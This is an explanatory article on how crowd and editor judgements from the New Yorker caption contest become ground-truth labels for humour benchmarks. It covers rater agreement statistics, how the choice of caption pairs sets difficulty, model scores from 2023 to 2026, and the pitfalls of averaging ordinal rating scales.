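# Crowd ratings as ground truth for AI evaluation

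## What it means to use human judgement as ground truth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test and compare AI models. Most benchmarks come with an answer key. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has one correct option per question, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. No one can write such a key for which of two jokes is funnier, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. For qualities like these, benchmark makers collect human judgements, turn them into right answers, and score models on how often they match. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses benchmarks of both kinds. It takes the correct answers for MMLU from an objective key, and those for Chatbot Arena from the votes of people who compared two chatbots' answers.

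A question can lack an answer key because it is a question of value, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost or which of several options suits a user. Alexander and Kling (2026), who give these examples in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, argue that accuracy is undefined for such questions. They consider agreement with human answers a weak substitute, because the humans are themselves uncertain and a model could reason well and still reach different answers. For creative work, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, adopt the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's definition, under which a domain is creative when the people in the field (editors, juries, voters) decide what a work is worth and no standard is fixed in advance. If that is right, human judgement of a joke or a story is the only possible answer key rather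 than a substitute for one. Much of the argument about human-judged benchmarks is about which of these descriptions fits the quality being measured.

### From one caption to a score

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turns this contest into a benchmark. One of its cartoons shows absurdly large mugs, and the winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" The caption is what benchmarks call an *item*, the thing that people judge.

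The people who judge a caption are the *raters*. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's rating page, where readers call a caption unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, and these answers count as 1, 2 and 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten readers rate the cow caption: four call it unfunny, four somewhat funny and two funny. Someone then combines their answers into one value, usually the mean, which here is (4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 1.8. Suppose also that a rival caption for the same cartoon, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", averages 1.3. The makers of the benchmark then record the cow caption as the better one. That record is the *label*, the value that counts as the right answer. (In the actual benchmark, the cow caption has its label because it was a finalist in the contest and the other was not.) A model then gets the cartoon, or a description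 of it, together with both captions, and has to pick one. Its score is the share of pairs on which its choice matches the label. Random guessing would score about 50%.

Each step discards information. Eight votes for "somewhat funny" and two for "unfunny" also average 1.8, so the mean doesn't show whether a caption divided its readers or mildly pleased most of them. The label doesn't show the size of the gap, since 1.8 against 1.3 yields the same right answer as 1.8 against 1.79. The score then gives one point for a match on either pair.

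In practice, researchers use *ground truth* to mean the full set of labels against which they score models, whether or not those labels are true. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that the term strictly refers to the true value of whatever the raters were trying to capture, which may be unknown or contested. Because that value is not available for every item, benchmark makers use "gold" labels, often from experts, or "silver" labels, which combine several raters' answers, for instance by majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes ground truth as something that people manufacture through a series of choices, many of them invisible.

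The rule for combining answers is one of those choices, and it can produce odd results. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes a dataset of Reddit comments that raters labelled by choosing emotions from a list. Five people read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. The dataset's rule kept any emotion chosen by at least two raters, so the label became "approval", although only two of the five had chosen it. This is not an isolated case. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people to judge 300 items from ten published benchmarks, most of them about social understanding and language. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the published label, and for more than a quarter of the items, fewer than half did.

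### Where the judgements come from

The caption readers gave *ratings on a scale*, meaning that each looked at one item and picked a category. Ratings put all items on a common scale only if raters use the categories the same way, which is a big assumption. In a *pairwise vote*, the rater sees two items and picks the better one, as visitors to chatbot leaderboards do, without having to decide how good either is. Each vote compares only one pair, so ranking many items requires a statistical model to combine the votes.

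Raters and pairwise voters answer a question that a researcher asked. Spangher and colleagues call such judgements elicited, and contrast them with *found* judgements, which are choices that people made for their own purposes and that researchers collected later. Found judgements come in three kinds. Gatekeepers decide yes or no on every submission, such as whether to accept a paper or merge a code change. Expert curators, such as magazine editors and prize juries, pick a few winners from a large pool. Community votes include upvotes, citations and follows. Many of these choices had consequences for the people who made them, and they are plentiful enough that the dataset Spangher and colleagues assembled holds 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. But nobody asked these people the benchmark's question. For example, an editor who passed over a caption may have found it unfunny, or may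 already have had a similar one among the finalists.

A benchmark's question can take a different form from the human judgements it is based on. In the example above, scale ratings became a choice between two captions. Hessel and colleagues do something similar with editors' picks, pairing a finalist with a caption that did not make the final. A model may thus face what looks like a pairwise vote even though no human compared the two items directly.

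### Reliability and validity

Harvey and colleagues argue that collecting labels is a form of measurement, and measurement theory has terms for what can go wrong with it. The *construct* is the quality being measured, such as funniness or helpfulness. *Reliability* is how far the measurement would give the same result with other raters or on another occasion. *Validity* is how far the measurement reflects the construct it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) quotes a shorter version of reliability and validity (can it be repeated, and is it right?) and uses a person's height as an everyday example.

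Write h for the true height and ĥₙ for the nth reading of the tape. Then

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error of that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings closes in on h. Now let the person keep on shoes with 3 cm soles. Every reading becomes h + 3 + εₙ. The readings agree with one another exactly as well as before, and the average of a thousand of them closes in, with great precision, on the wrong number. This measurement is reliable and still invalid. Jacobs and Wallach have a less innocent example in the heights that people give on dating websites, where both sexes overstate and men do so more often and by more. A man who adds 5 cm today will presumably add them again next week.

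Whether measuring people's height with their shoes on spoils the measurement depends on the construct being measured. Someone who designs doorways wants to know how tall people are in shoes, so the same readings are fine for that purpose. Calling a set of labels valid therefore makes no sense without saying what they are labels of.

Averaging funniness ratings from more people reduces the random error in a caption's score, but it doesn't remove a bias the raters share, such as a preference for short captions regardless of how funny they are.

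### How far raters agree

Teams that collect labels usually can't find out the true value, so they tend to measure *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often raters give the same item the same judgement. The raw percentage makes raters look more reliable than they are when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 captions into funny and not funny.

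| | Rater B: funny | Rater B: not funny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: funny | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Rater A: not funny | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

They agree on 88 captions out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them calls 91% of captions unfunny, and two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would agree most of the time too. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, for which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula

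κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. Here chance would produce agreement on "funny" in 0.09 × 0.09 of cases and on "not funny" in 0.91 × 0.91, so Pₑ is about 0.836. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the captions that either rater found funny, they agreed on only 3 out of 15. Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which matters when different readers see different captions.

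Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* presents a real table in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were on "yes". When the same 53 agreements are split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rises to 0.77. A low kappa can therefore result from careless raters or from a lopsided set of items. To tell which, a reader needs the table, or at least the raw percentage agreement alongside kappa.

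Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat it as evidence of validity, since raters can misread the concept or a vague instruction in the same way. Even as evidence of reliability, agreement is incomplete, because it does not show whether the same rater would give the same answer a month later. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported measuring that.

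The terminology can also mislead. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* records a common usage in which agreement between raters is called reliability and agreement with a gold standard is called validity. When the gold standard is itself an average of ratings, the two differ very little. A model that matches it has agreed with a group of people who may or may not have been right.

### Preference as the target and preference as a proxy

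A label on a pair of captions can support the claim that a certain group preferred one of them. People often take it to also support the claim that the preferred caption is better. These claims are different if the whole group could be mistaken about which caption is better.

Kucharski recalls a livestock competition, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The crowd's guess was a *proxy* for the ox's weight, and a scale could have shown it to be wrong. Kucharski contrasts this with LIBOR, an interest rate that was simply the average of estimates submitted by banks. For traders trying to predict LIBOR, that average was the *target*, so there was no separate true value to check it against. But anyone who used LIBOR to find out what banks really paid to borrow was using it as a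 proxy.

A group's preference is the ground truth by definition when the construct being measured is that preference, as when we want to know which caption a caption contest's readers rate higher on average. The label can still misestimate the preference, because it rests on a sample of readers on a particular day, but more ratings will reduce that error. The preference is only a proxy when the construct has a standard outside the group. A user may prefer a confident answer about a drug dose to a hesitant one, and the vote will record that preference accurately, but the confident answer is not the more helpful one if it has the dose wrong.

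It is harder to say whether ratings of funniness are the target or a proxy. How funny a joke is seems to depend only on how its audience reacts, so the answer depends on who the audience is. If "funny" means funny to the people who rate captions on the contest's website, their ratings are the target. If it means funny to the general public, the ratings are a proxy, because the raters aren't a random sample of the public. The ratings are also a proxy if "funny" means well made, a quality that an experienced editor might see and the crowd miss.

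Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put a closely related choice into symbols. Perhaps each item j has a single true value μⱼ that holds for everyone, and a rater who departs from it has made an error. Or perhaps each rater i has a truth of their own,

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is the lasting difference between that rater's view of the item and the shared one. Then some of the disagreement is not error at all. Chew and colleagues find the single truth reasonable for recognising digits or objects and doubtful for sentiment or offensiveness, and humour surely belongs with sentiment. An average rating still means something there, but it is a fact about the readers. Someone who finds the cow caption dull has not got anything wrong.

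*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may play when their judgements help train language models. They may extend the judgement of the system's designers, provide evidence about a fact or a community's preferences, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that agreement statistics make sense when raters are trying to match an external standard or the designers' own, but not when they represent a population, because people with different tastes ought to give different answers. A low kappa among caption raters should therefore worry anyone who believes in a single true funniness, but it does not undermine the claim that readers on average preferred one caption.

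Published benchmarks can easily conflate how funny a caption is with how well a crowd liked it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, includes one in which a model must choose the "funniest" of several captions, with the crowd's ranking as the answer key. *Anamnesis* (2026) uses the same contest for a task it describes as choosing the funnier caption, with the contest's result as the gold label. Hessel and colleagues are more careful. They warn that the editors' selections are not ground truth for funniness and that their tasks test only the prediction of average preferences. Predicting what others will laugh at is a separate skill, and even professionals do it unreliably. Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*, remarks in the paper by Zhang and colleagues that if people could do it infallibly, no joke would ever fall flat. A model that had merely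 learned the habits of the contest's voters could do well on any of these benchmarks, where a model with an excellent but unusual sense of humour would do badly.

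## How the New Yorker caption contest becomes a benchmark

*The New Yorker* has run its caption contest since 2005 and had reached about 900 cartoons by 2024. Because the contest wasn't designed to test AI models, the researchers who turned it into benchmarks had to use the captions, ratings and editors' choices that the magazine's weekly routine produced, and that routine limits what the labels can mean.

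### The weekly procedure

An average contest draws a little over 6,000 entries. According to Zhang and colleagues, the magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or aren't humorous. The rest go to the rating website, where readers score them on the three-point scale from unfunny (1) to funny (3). After seeing these ratings, the editors choose three finalists. Readers then vote for the winner, according to Hessel and colleagues, though Zhang and colleagues don't mention this step.

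The introduction to Zhang and colleagues' paper says instead that the captions with the highest ratings win. That can't be right as stated, because Hessel and colleagues took three captions per rated contest from the crowd's top five that the editors had not picked, which would be impossible if the top three always became the finalists. The papers also disagree about when public rating began. Zhang and colleagues date it to contest 530, about eight years before their 2024 paper, but Hessel and colleagues have ratings from contest 508 on, and Spangher and colleagues from contest 510, so some form of the system must have been running earlier.

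The crowd's label and the editors' label are not independent, because the editors see the ratings before they choose. If the editors read only the 200 best-rated captions, for example, their finalists would all have high ratings however much their taste differed from the public's, and a model that had learned only the public's taste would beat chance at predicting the editors' choices. It is unclear how heavily the editors rely on the ratings. The staff's first filter also affects both labels, since neither the crowd nor the editors at the final stage judge the captions it removes.

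Zhang and colleagues released the ratings for 365 contests, numbered between 530 and 895. The dataset holds about 2.2 million captions and 284,183,913 ratings, given in the paper's abstract as "over 250 million". Contests received about 780,000 ratings on average, ranging from 31,173 to more than 2.2 million. Captions averaged roughly 130 ratings each, but the ratings are very unevenly spread because the website shows well-rated captions more often. Researchers rank each contest's captions by average rating, and the benchmarks differ in how they use that ranking.

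### Finalists against ordinary entries

In a paper first posted in 2022, Hessel and colleagues built three tasks. In *matching*, a model sees a cartoon and five captions and picks the one written for it, so the answer key is a matter of fact. In *explanation*, the model explains why a caption is funny, and people compare its explanation with a human one. In *quality ranking*, the model picks the better of two captions for the same cartoon. Only this task takes its answer key from judgements of how good the captions are.

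The team combined two collections to get 704 usable cartoons. One begins at contest 508 and has crowd ratings. The other covers contests 1 to 507 and has entries and finalists but no ratings. For each contest, the team first assembled a set of good captions, including the editors' three finalists wherever the data had them. Where ratings existed, they also took the crowd's top five captions, grouped those with similar meanings, and drew three, so that the same joke would not appear twice.

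Hessel and colleagues then paired each good caption with a rival that was "just okay". In the rated contests, they drew rivals from the middle third by average rating. The older contests had no ratings, so the team trained a language model to tell the 1,000 best-rated entries of a contest from the 1,000 worst-rated, using only the text of the captions. The model was about 65% accurate. They used it to discard the least promising quarter of the unrated entries. Many of the discarded entries were full of typos or had the sender's email address attached. In all contests, they thinned out near-duplicates (one cartoon of monsters eating New York had drawn about 100 versions of "tastes like chicken"). Finally, they matched each rival to its good caption on length, punctuation and the text-only model's estimate of quality, so that a model could not identify the good caption just by choosing the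 shorter or tidier one.

*CrowdAcc* is a model's accuracy on the pairs with a crowd favourite, and *NYAcc* is its accuracy on the pairs with an editors' finalist. Reporting them separately was a good decision, but the two scores do not cover the same contests. Of the 704 contests, 452 have no ratings (contests 1 to 507, less 55 that Hessel and colleagues dropped for poor image quality), so CrowdAcc rests on about 250. NYAcc rests on about 600, excluding 25 early contests that lack the entries to draw rivals from. The team ended up with 2,646 good captions at three or six per contest, so only about 180 contests must have supplied six and count towards both scores.

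A gap between a model's two scores can therefore have several causes. The crowd and the editors may have different preferences. The editors' pairs also come mostly from older contests, and the captions set against the editors' picks come mostly from the cruder text-only filter, which could easily have left in some very funny entries that the editors passed over. The editors' label may also vary in meaning, because the editors presumably chose without the website's ratings in the older contests but had them in the later ones.

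Later users of the task often describe its labels wrongly. *Anamnesis* describes the label as recording which caption won the contest. The training prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a paper on teaching language models creative association, presents one of the two captions as "a winning caption". Only one caption per contest can win the readers' vote, so at most about a quarter of the good captions are winners. The rest are losing finalists or crowd favourites that never reached the final. The benchmark treats all three finalists alike, so the readers' final vote does not affect the labels.

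Spangher and colleagues build the editors' label to deal more directly with its dependence on the crowd. For each contest, they pool the three finalists with the 20 best-rated captions that the editors did not choose and 60 other entries. Crowd preferences alone give a model little help in separating the finalists from those 20. However, the finalists came from the magazine's data feed and the other entries from the rating platform, and the two sources format text differently. A simple classifier used formatting alone to reach an AUC of 0.996, meaning that it scored a random finalist above a random other entry 99.6% of the time. The corrected AUC was 0.730. The same problem can arise whenever good captions and their rivals come from different sources.

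### Labels from the crowd's ranking

Zhang and colleagues use the crowd's ranking to measure how well models *write* captions. For each of 91 cartoons held out of training, a model writes ten captions. A judge compares these with four groups of ten human captions: those ranked 1–10, those ranked 200–209, those ranked 1000–1009, and ten from the middle of the ranking. In one version the judge decides which group is funnier overall. In the other it picks the funniest caption from each group and compares those two. The model's score is its win rate against each human group.

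The judge is itself a language model, because new captions have no crowd ratings. Zhang and colleagues chose it by testing how often candidate models picked human captions ranked 1–10 over those ranked 1000–1009. The crowd's ratings thus affect a model's score only indirectly, through the choice of judge. The GPT-4 models tended to pick whichever group came first, even after the two were swapped, so the researchers corrected for this by shifting the decision threshold to fit the crowd's preferences on a small set of examples.

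The caption task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* mixes one caption from a contest's top ten with nine ranked 1000–1009. The model gets a written description of the cartoon and has to pick the funniest caption. In one question, two people are having wine in a restaurant, and one is wearing a suit of armour. The right answer is "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged." The options that count as wrong include "Sorry. It's laundry day."

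GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote these descriptions for Zhang and colleagues' dataset. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4o's descriptions of 379 contest cartoons and found faults in 89 of them, or 23.5%. Some faults were small, but one description had a turtle facing a snake when the cartoon shows a snake halfway through swallowing a calf-like animal. A model can't judge captions well from a description that wrong. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between two captions only from 70% to 73%, however, so bad descriptions explain only a little of the difficulty.

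### What "three standard deviations" must mean

Zhang and colleagues also used the ratings to train models, which required a large number of pairs with a clear preference. They kept a pair only if the better caption w and the worse caption l satisfied

R(w) − R(l) ≥ 3 · √(s(w)² + s(l)²),

where R is a caption's average rating and s, according to the paper, is the standard deviation of its ratings. The appendix repeats the phrase "three standard deviations apart". Taken literally, the rule would leave almost nothing to train on.

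To see why, take a hypothetical caption that 40% of raters call unfunny, 38% somewhat funny and 22% funny. Its average is 1.82, the same as the average for top-ten captions in the dataset, and its standard deviation is about 0.77. A gap of three standard deviations would be 2.3, but two averages on a scale from 1 to 3 can differ by at most 2. Even in the most favourable case, where every rater called the rival caption unfunny, the better caption would need an average of at least 1.9, and at exactly 1.9 it would pass only if 90% of raters said "somewhat funny" and the other 10% said "unfunny". Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs from each contest, which they could not have found this way.

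The rule makes sense if s is the *standard error* of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. The standard error measures how much the average would vary if different readers had rated the caption, while the standard deviation measures how much individual readers differ. If the caption above has 821 ratings, the typical number for the top 5% of entries, its standard error is about 0.027. A rival with 85 ratings, which is typical of the bottom half, has an average of 1.20 and a standard error of about 0.053 if 84% of its ratings are unfunny, 12% somewhat funny and 4% funny. The two averages then need to differ by only about 0.18, and they differ by 0.62. Pairs like this are plentiful, so the researchers almost certainly used standard errors.

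The literal reading would require practically everybody to prefer the better caption in a training pair, while the plausible one only lets us be confident that its average rating is higher. The pair in the invented example passes the test by a wide margin, yet one random rating of each caption favours the better one about 53% of the time, ties 39% of the time and favours the worse one 8% of the time. The rule also lets through smaller differences when both captions have many ratings. So it is not surprising that the reward models Zhang and colleagues tried (models that learn to give preferred captions higher scores) ordered only 72% to 74% of such pairs correctly.

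### How the choice of pairs sets the difficulty

All these tasks involve picking the funnier caption, but they differ widely in which captions they compare. The table gives the competing caption's approximate rank in a contest with 6,000 entries.

| Task | Caption that counts as right | Rival | Rival's place | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues, crowd pairs | From the crowd's top five | Middle third by rating | Ranks 2,000–4,000 | 50% |
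| Hessel and colleagues, editors' pairs, rated contests | Editors' finalist | Middle third by rating | Ranks 2,000–4,000 | 50% |
| Hessel and colleagues, editors' pairs, unrated contests | Editors' finalist | Entry that passed the text-only filter | Unknown | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, test of judges | Ranks 1–10 | Ranks 1000–1009 | Top 17% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, harder pairs | Ranks 30–39 | Ranks 300–309 | Top 5% | 50% |
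| *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* | From the top ten | Nine from ranks 1000–1009 | Top 17% | 10% |

A caption ranked 1,000th has beaten five-sixths of the entries. Zhang and colleagues compare single captions from ranks 1–10 with single captions from ranks 1000–1009, and describe this as exactly the task of Hessel and colleagues. The form is the same, but Hessel and colleagues pair the top captions with lower-rated ones than Zhang and colleagues do. They also match captions on length and estimated quality, which removes clues that the rank-based pairs may still contain. It is hard to tell in advance which version should be easier, but accuracies on the two are not interchangeable.

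Zhou and colleagues show how much the gap in rank matters. They gave GPT-4o the cartoon's description, the two captions, an explanation of each joke and five solved examples. It chose correctly on 67.3% of pairs when one caption ranked 1–10 and the other 1000–1009, but on only 53.9% when they ranked 30–39 and 300–309. Both tests used the same model, contests and raters. A benchmark maker can therefore lower a model's score from moderately good to barely above chance by choosing closer pairs. Closer pairs are also more likely to have the wrong label, since a small difference between two average ratings can more easily be due to who happened to rate the captions.

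The number of options has an even larger effect. GPT-4o scored 23% on the ten-caption task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, compared with 67% on pairs. Suppose a model forms a noisy impression of how funny each caption is and picks the one that seems funniest. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the better caption beats any one rival 67% of the time, it will beat nine such rivals at once about 23% of the time. (The Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a different noise distribution, gives 18%.) The low score is therefore roughly what one would expect from GPT-4o's performance on pairs, and isn't evidence of a further weakness.

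### Model scores from 2023 to 2026

The first full set of results is from 2023, when Hessel and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to their paper. Working from written descriptions and five solved examples, GPT-4 reached a CrowdAcc of 73.3% and an NYAcc of 68.2%. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 (trained further on the benchmark's own examples) scored 64.8% on CrowdAcc and 69.8% on NYAcc. GPT-3's higher NYAcc may reflect this training more than any taste it shares with the editors. By the counts above, about seven in ten of the pairs carry the editors' label, so fine-tuning mostly taught it to predict editors. On matching, GPT-4 scored 84.5%, where guessing gives 20%. Judges preferred a human explanation of the joke to GPT-4's in about two-thirds of comparisons.

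In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared captions written by language models with human contest entries. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which group of captions was funnier overall. In earlier tests, it had preferred the human top ten to the captions ranked 1000–1009 77.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo rated Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus above the human top ten, out of 6,000 entries, in 54.4% of comparisons and above middling human captions in 88.5%. The figures for GPT-4o were 44.5% and 86.8%. But paid crowd workers preferred Claude's captions to the top ten only 35.4% of the time, and a former *New Yorker* editor hardly ever did. The researchers had tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge only on human captions, and its success there did not carry over to Claude's captions, which were wordier and perhaps closer to its own style.

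In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, from early 2025, the models that reason at length before answering did no better at captions than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 23%, DeepSeek R1 20%, and OpenAI's o3-mini 16%, although o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o on the benchmark as a whole. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so their exact order means little.

The largest improvements since then have come from training on the contest itself. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 others. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with public weights, in three stages. They trained it first on discussions and guides by experienced caption writers, then on worked analyses of how captions resolve the oddity in a cartoon, and finally with rewards for right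 answers and for reasoning that fitted the picture and the writers' advice on style. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the caption that counts as right.

| Model | Hessel pairs | Ranks 1–10 v 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 v 300–309 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | 67.3 | 53.9 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | – | 82.4 | 63.2 | Zhou and colleagues |
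| OpenAI o3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 | Vural and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 | Vural and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, after the three stages | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 | Vural and colleagues |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points on the easier rank-based pairs. Earlier prompts had already given it explanations of the jokes, and asking it to play a lawyer, a literature student or Bob Mankoff had made little difference. The extra training probably taught it what this particular crowd likes. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), which introduces a rival humour benchmark, cites this work to argue that the caption tasks measure both understanding a joke and sharing an audience's taste.

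Vural and colleagues' gains depend heavily on which pairs are tested. Their training added about 20 points on Hessel and colleagues' pairs, 9 on the easier rank-based pairs and almost nothing on the harder ones. Their model is well ahead of o3 in one column and clearly behind it in the next, so which model seems the better judge of captions depends on the column. They based the training on cartoons that Hessel and colleagues annotated, and some of what the model learned may be specific to how that benchmark chooses its finalists and rivals. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test of 350 pairs. If that was the size, even o3's 54.6% could be due to chance.

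Comparisons across years need similar care. o3's score of 62.9% on Hessel and colleagues' pairs is lower than either of GPT-4's scores from 2023, but o3 had to interpret the cartoon itself, while GPT-4 got a human-written description and solved examples. o3 also dates from 2025, and it is an open question how well the strongest models of late 2026 can predict the preferences of the contest's crowd or its editors.

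## What happens when a rating scale is averaged

NEXT, the software that collects the contest's ratings, stores "unfunny", "somewhat funny" and "funny" as 1, 2 and 3. Hessel and colleagues and later benchmark makers use each caption's mean. But the readers' answers form an *ordinal scale*, which means that we know their order and not the distances between them. Averaging the numbers treats the step from "unfunny" to "somewhat funny" as equal to the step from "somewhat funny" to "funny".

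### Two captions with the same mean

Suppose that 80% of readers call caption A unfunny and 20% call it funny, while 60% call caption B unfunny and 40% call it somewhat funny. If we number the answers 1, 2 and 3, both captions average 1.4. If we think the step up to "funny" is worth twice as much as the step up to "somewhat funny", we can use 0, 1 and 3, and caption A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. If we think the first step is worth more, we can use 0, 2 and 3, and caption B leads by 0.8 to 0.6. All three numberings keep the answers in the right order, and we can't tell from the clicks which one to prefer.

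If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the numbers for the three answers, a caption's average is

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (share at least somewhat funny) + (v₃ − v₂) × (share funny).

When the ratings on a three-point scale are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1 plus the share of raters who chose at least the middle rating plus the share who chose the top one. These shares are 20% and 20% for caption A and 40% and 0% for caption B, so both average 1.4. A caption that leads on both shares has the higher average under any numbering that keeps the order. Here each caption leads on one share, so which has the higher average depends on the numbering.

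Renumbering a scale while keeping its steps equal doesn't change how the averages rank, but it can change which items fall within a given percentage of the best. Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, number the contest's answers 0, ½ and 1, which ranks the captions exactly as 1, 2 and 3 would. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020), which develops algorithms for finding every option nearly as good as the best, counts captions rated within 20% of the funniest one. If the best caption averages 2.0 on the 1–3 scale, the cutoff is 1.6. On the 0–1 scale the same caption averages 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.4, which corresponds to 1.8 on the 1–3 scale. With the same answers from readers, a caption averaging 1.7 on the 1–3 scale is therefore nearly as good as the best on that scale but not on the 0–1 scale.

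### Latent quality and thresholds

The *ordered-probit model* avoids choosing numbers for the answers. It assumes that behind each rating lies a reaction on a continuous scale that nobody observes, the *latent quality*. Reactions to item j follow a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, the item's spread. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, cut the scale into three regions. A reader whose reaction falls below τ₁ answers "unfunny", one whose reaction falls between the thresholds answers "somewhat funny", and one whose reaction exceeds τ₂ answers "funny". If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

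P(unfunny) = Φ((τ₁ − μⱼ) / σⱼ),

P(somewhat funny) = Φ((τ₂ − μⱼ) / σⱼ) − Φ((τ₁ − μⱼ) / σⱼ),

P(funny) = 1 − Φ((τ₂ − μⱼ) / σⱼ).

The latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the thresholds at 0 and 1 without losing generality. The table shows the ratings two invented captions would then receive.

| | Caption X | Caption Y |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | −1 | −0.8 |
| Spread | 1.5 | 0.5 |
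| Unfunny | 74.8% | 94.5% |
| Somewhat funny | 16.1% | 5.5% |
| Funny | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| Mean rating | 1.34 | 1.05 |

Caption Y has a higher latent mean than caption X but a lower average rating. The typical reaction to either caption is below the first threshold, so only unusually favourable reactions raise the average. X has more of these because reactions to it vary more.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call this an inversion. They also demonstrate two other errors. In a false alarm, items with the same latent mean get different averages. With the thresholds above, for example, a caption with a latent mean of −1 averages 1.02 if its spread is 0.5 and 1.34 if its spread is 1.5. In a miss, items with different latent means get the same average.

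Y is not obviously the better caption, though. X leads on both shares, so it wins under every numbering of the answers. Y comes out ahead only because the model extends a bell curve into a region where there are no data. The extended curve implies that many readers who called X unfunny disliked it much more than the readers who called Y unfunny disliked Y. Readers couldn't report that difference because "unfunny" was the lowest answer available. An editor who wants to make at least some readers laugh would print X.

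A three-answer scale also offers no way to check the bell curve one caption at a time. Let z₁ be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with a probability equal to the caption's share of "unfunny" ratings, and z₂ the same for "unfunny" and "somewhat funny" together. With thresholds at 0 and 1,

σ = 1 / (z₂ − z₁) and μ = −z₁ / (z₂ − z₁).

If a caption has received all three answers, some mean and spread will reproduce its ratings perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. Scales with five or more answers can test the model, because two parameters can't match every possible pattern of ratings.

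### Reversals in published data

Liddell and Kruschke surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for this type of scale. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the number of articles as 68.

The best-known examples come from film ratings. The blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) fits two models to the star ratings of 30 films, an ordered-probit model and one that treats the stars as ordinary numbers. The models' rankings are quite different, including on whether film 10 is better than film 26. The ordered-probit model also reproduces the ratings much more closely, which is real evidence for it on a scale with this many answers. The slides *Ordinal Models* give figures for another pair of films. One film's average is 0.14 standard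 deviations higher, but its latent mean is 0.20 lower, and both differences are statistically significant. According to the slides, this pair was cherry-picked and nobody knows how often such conflicts occur.

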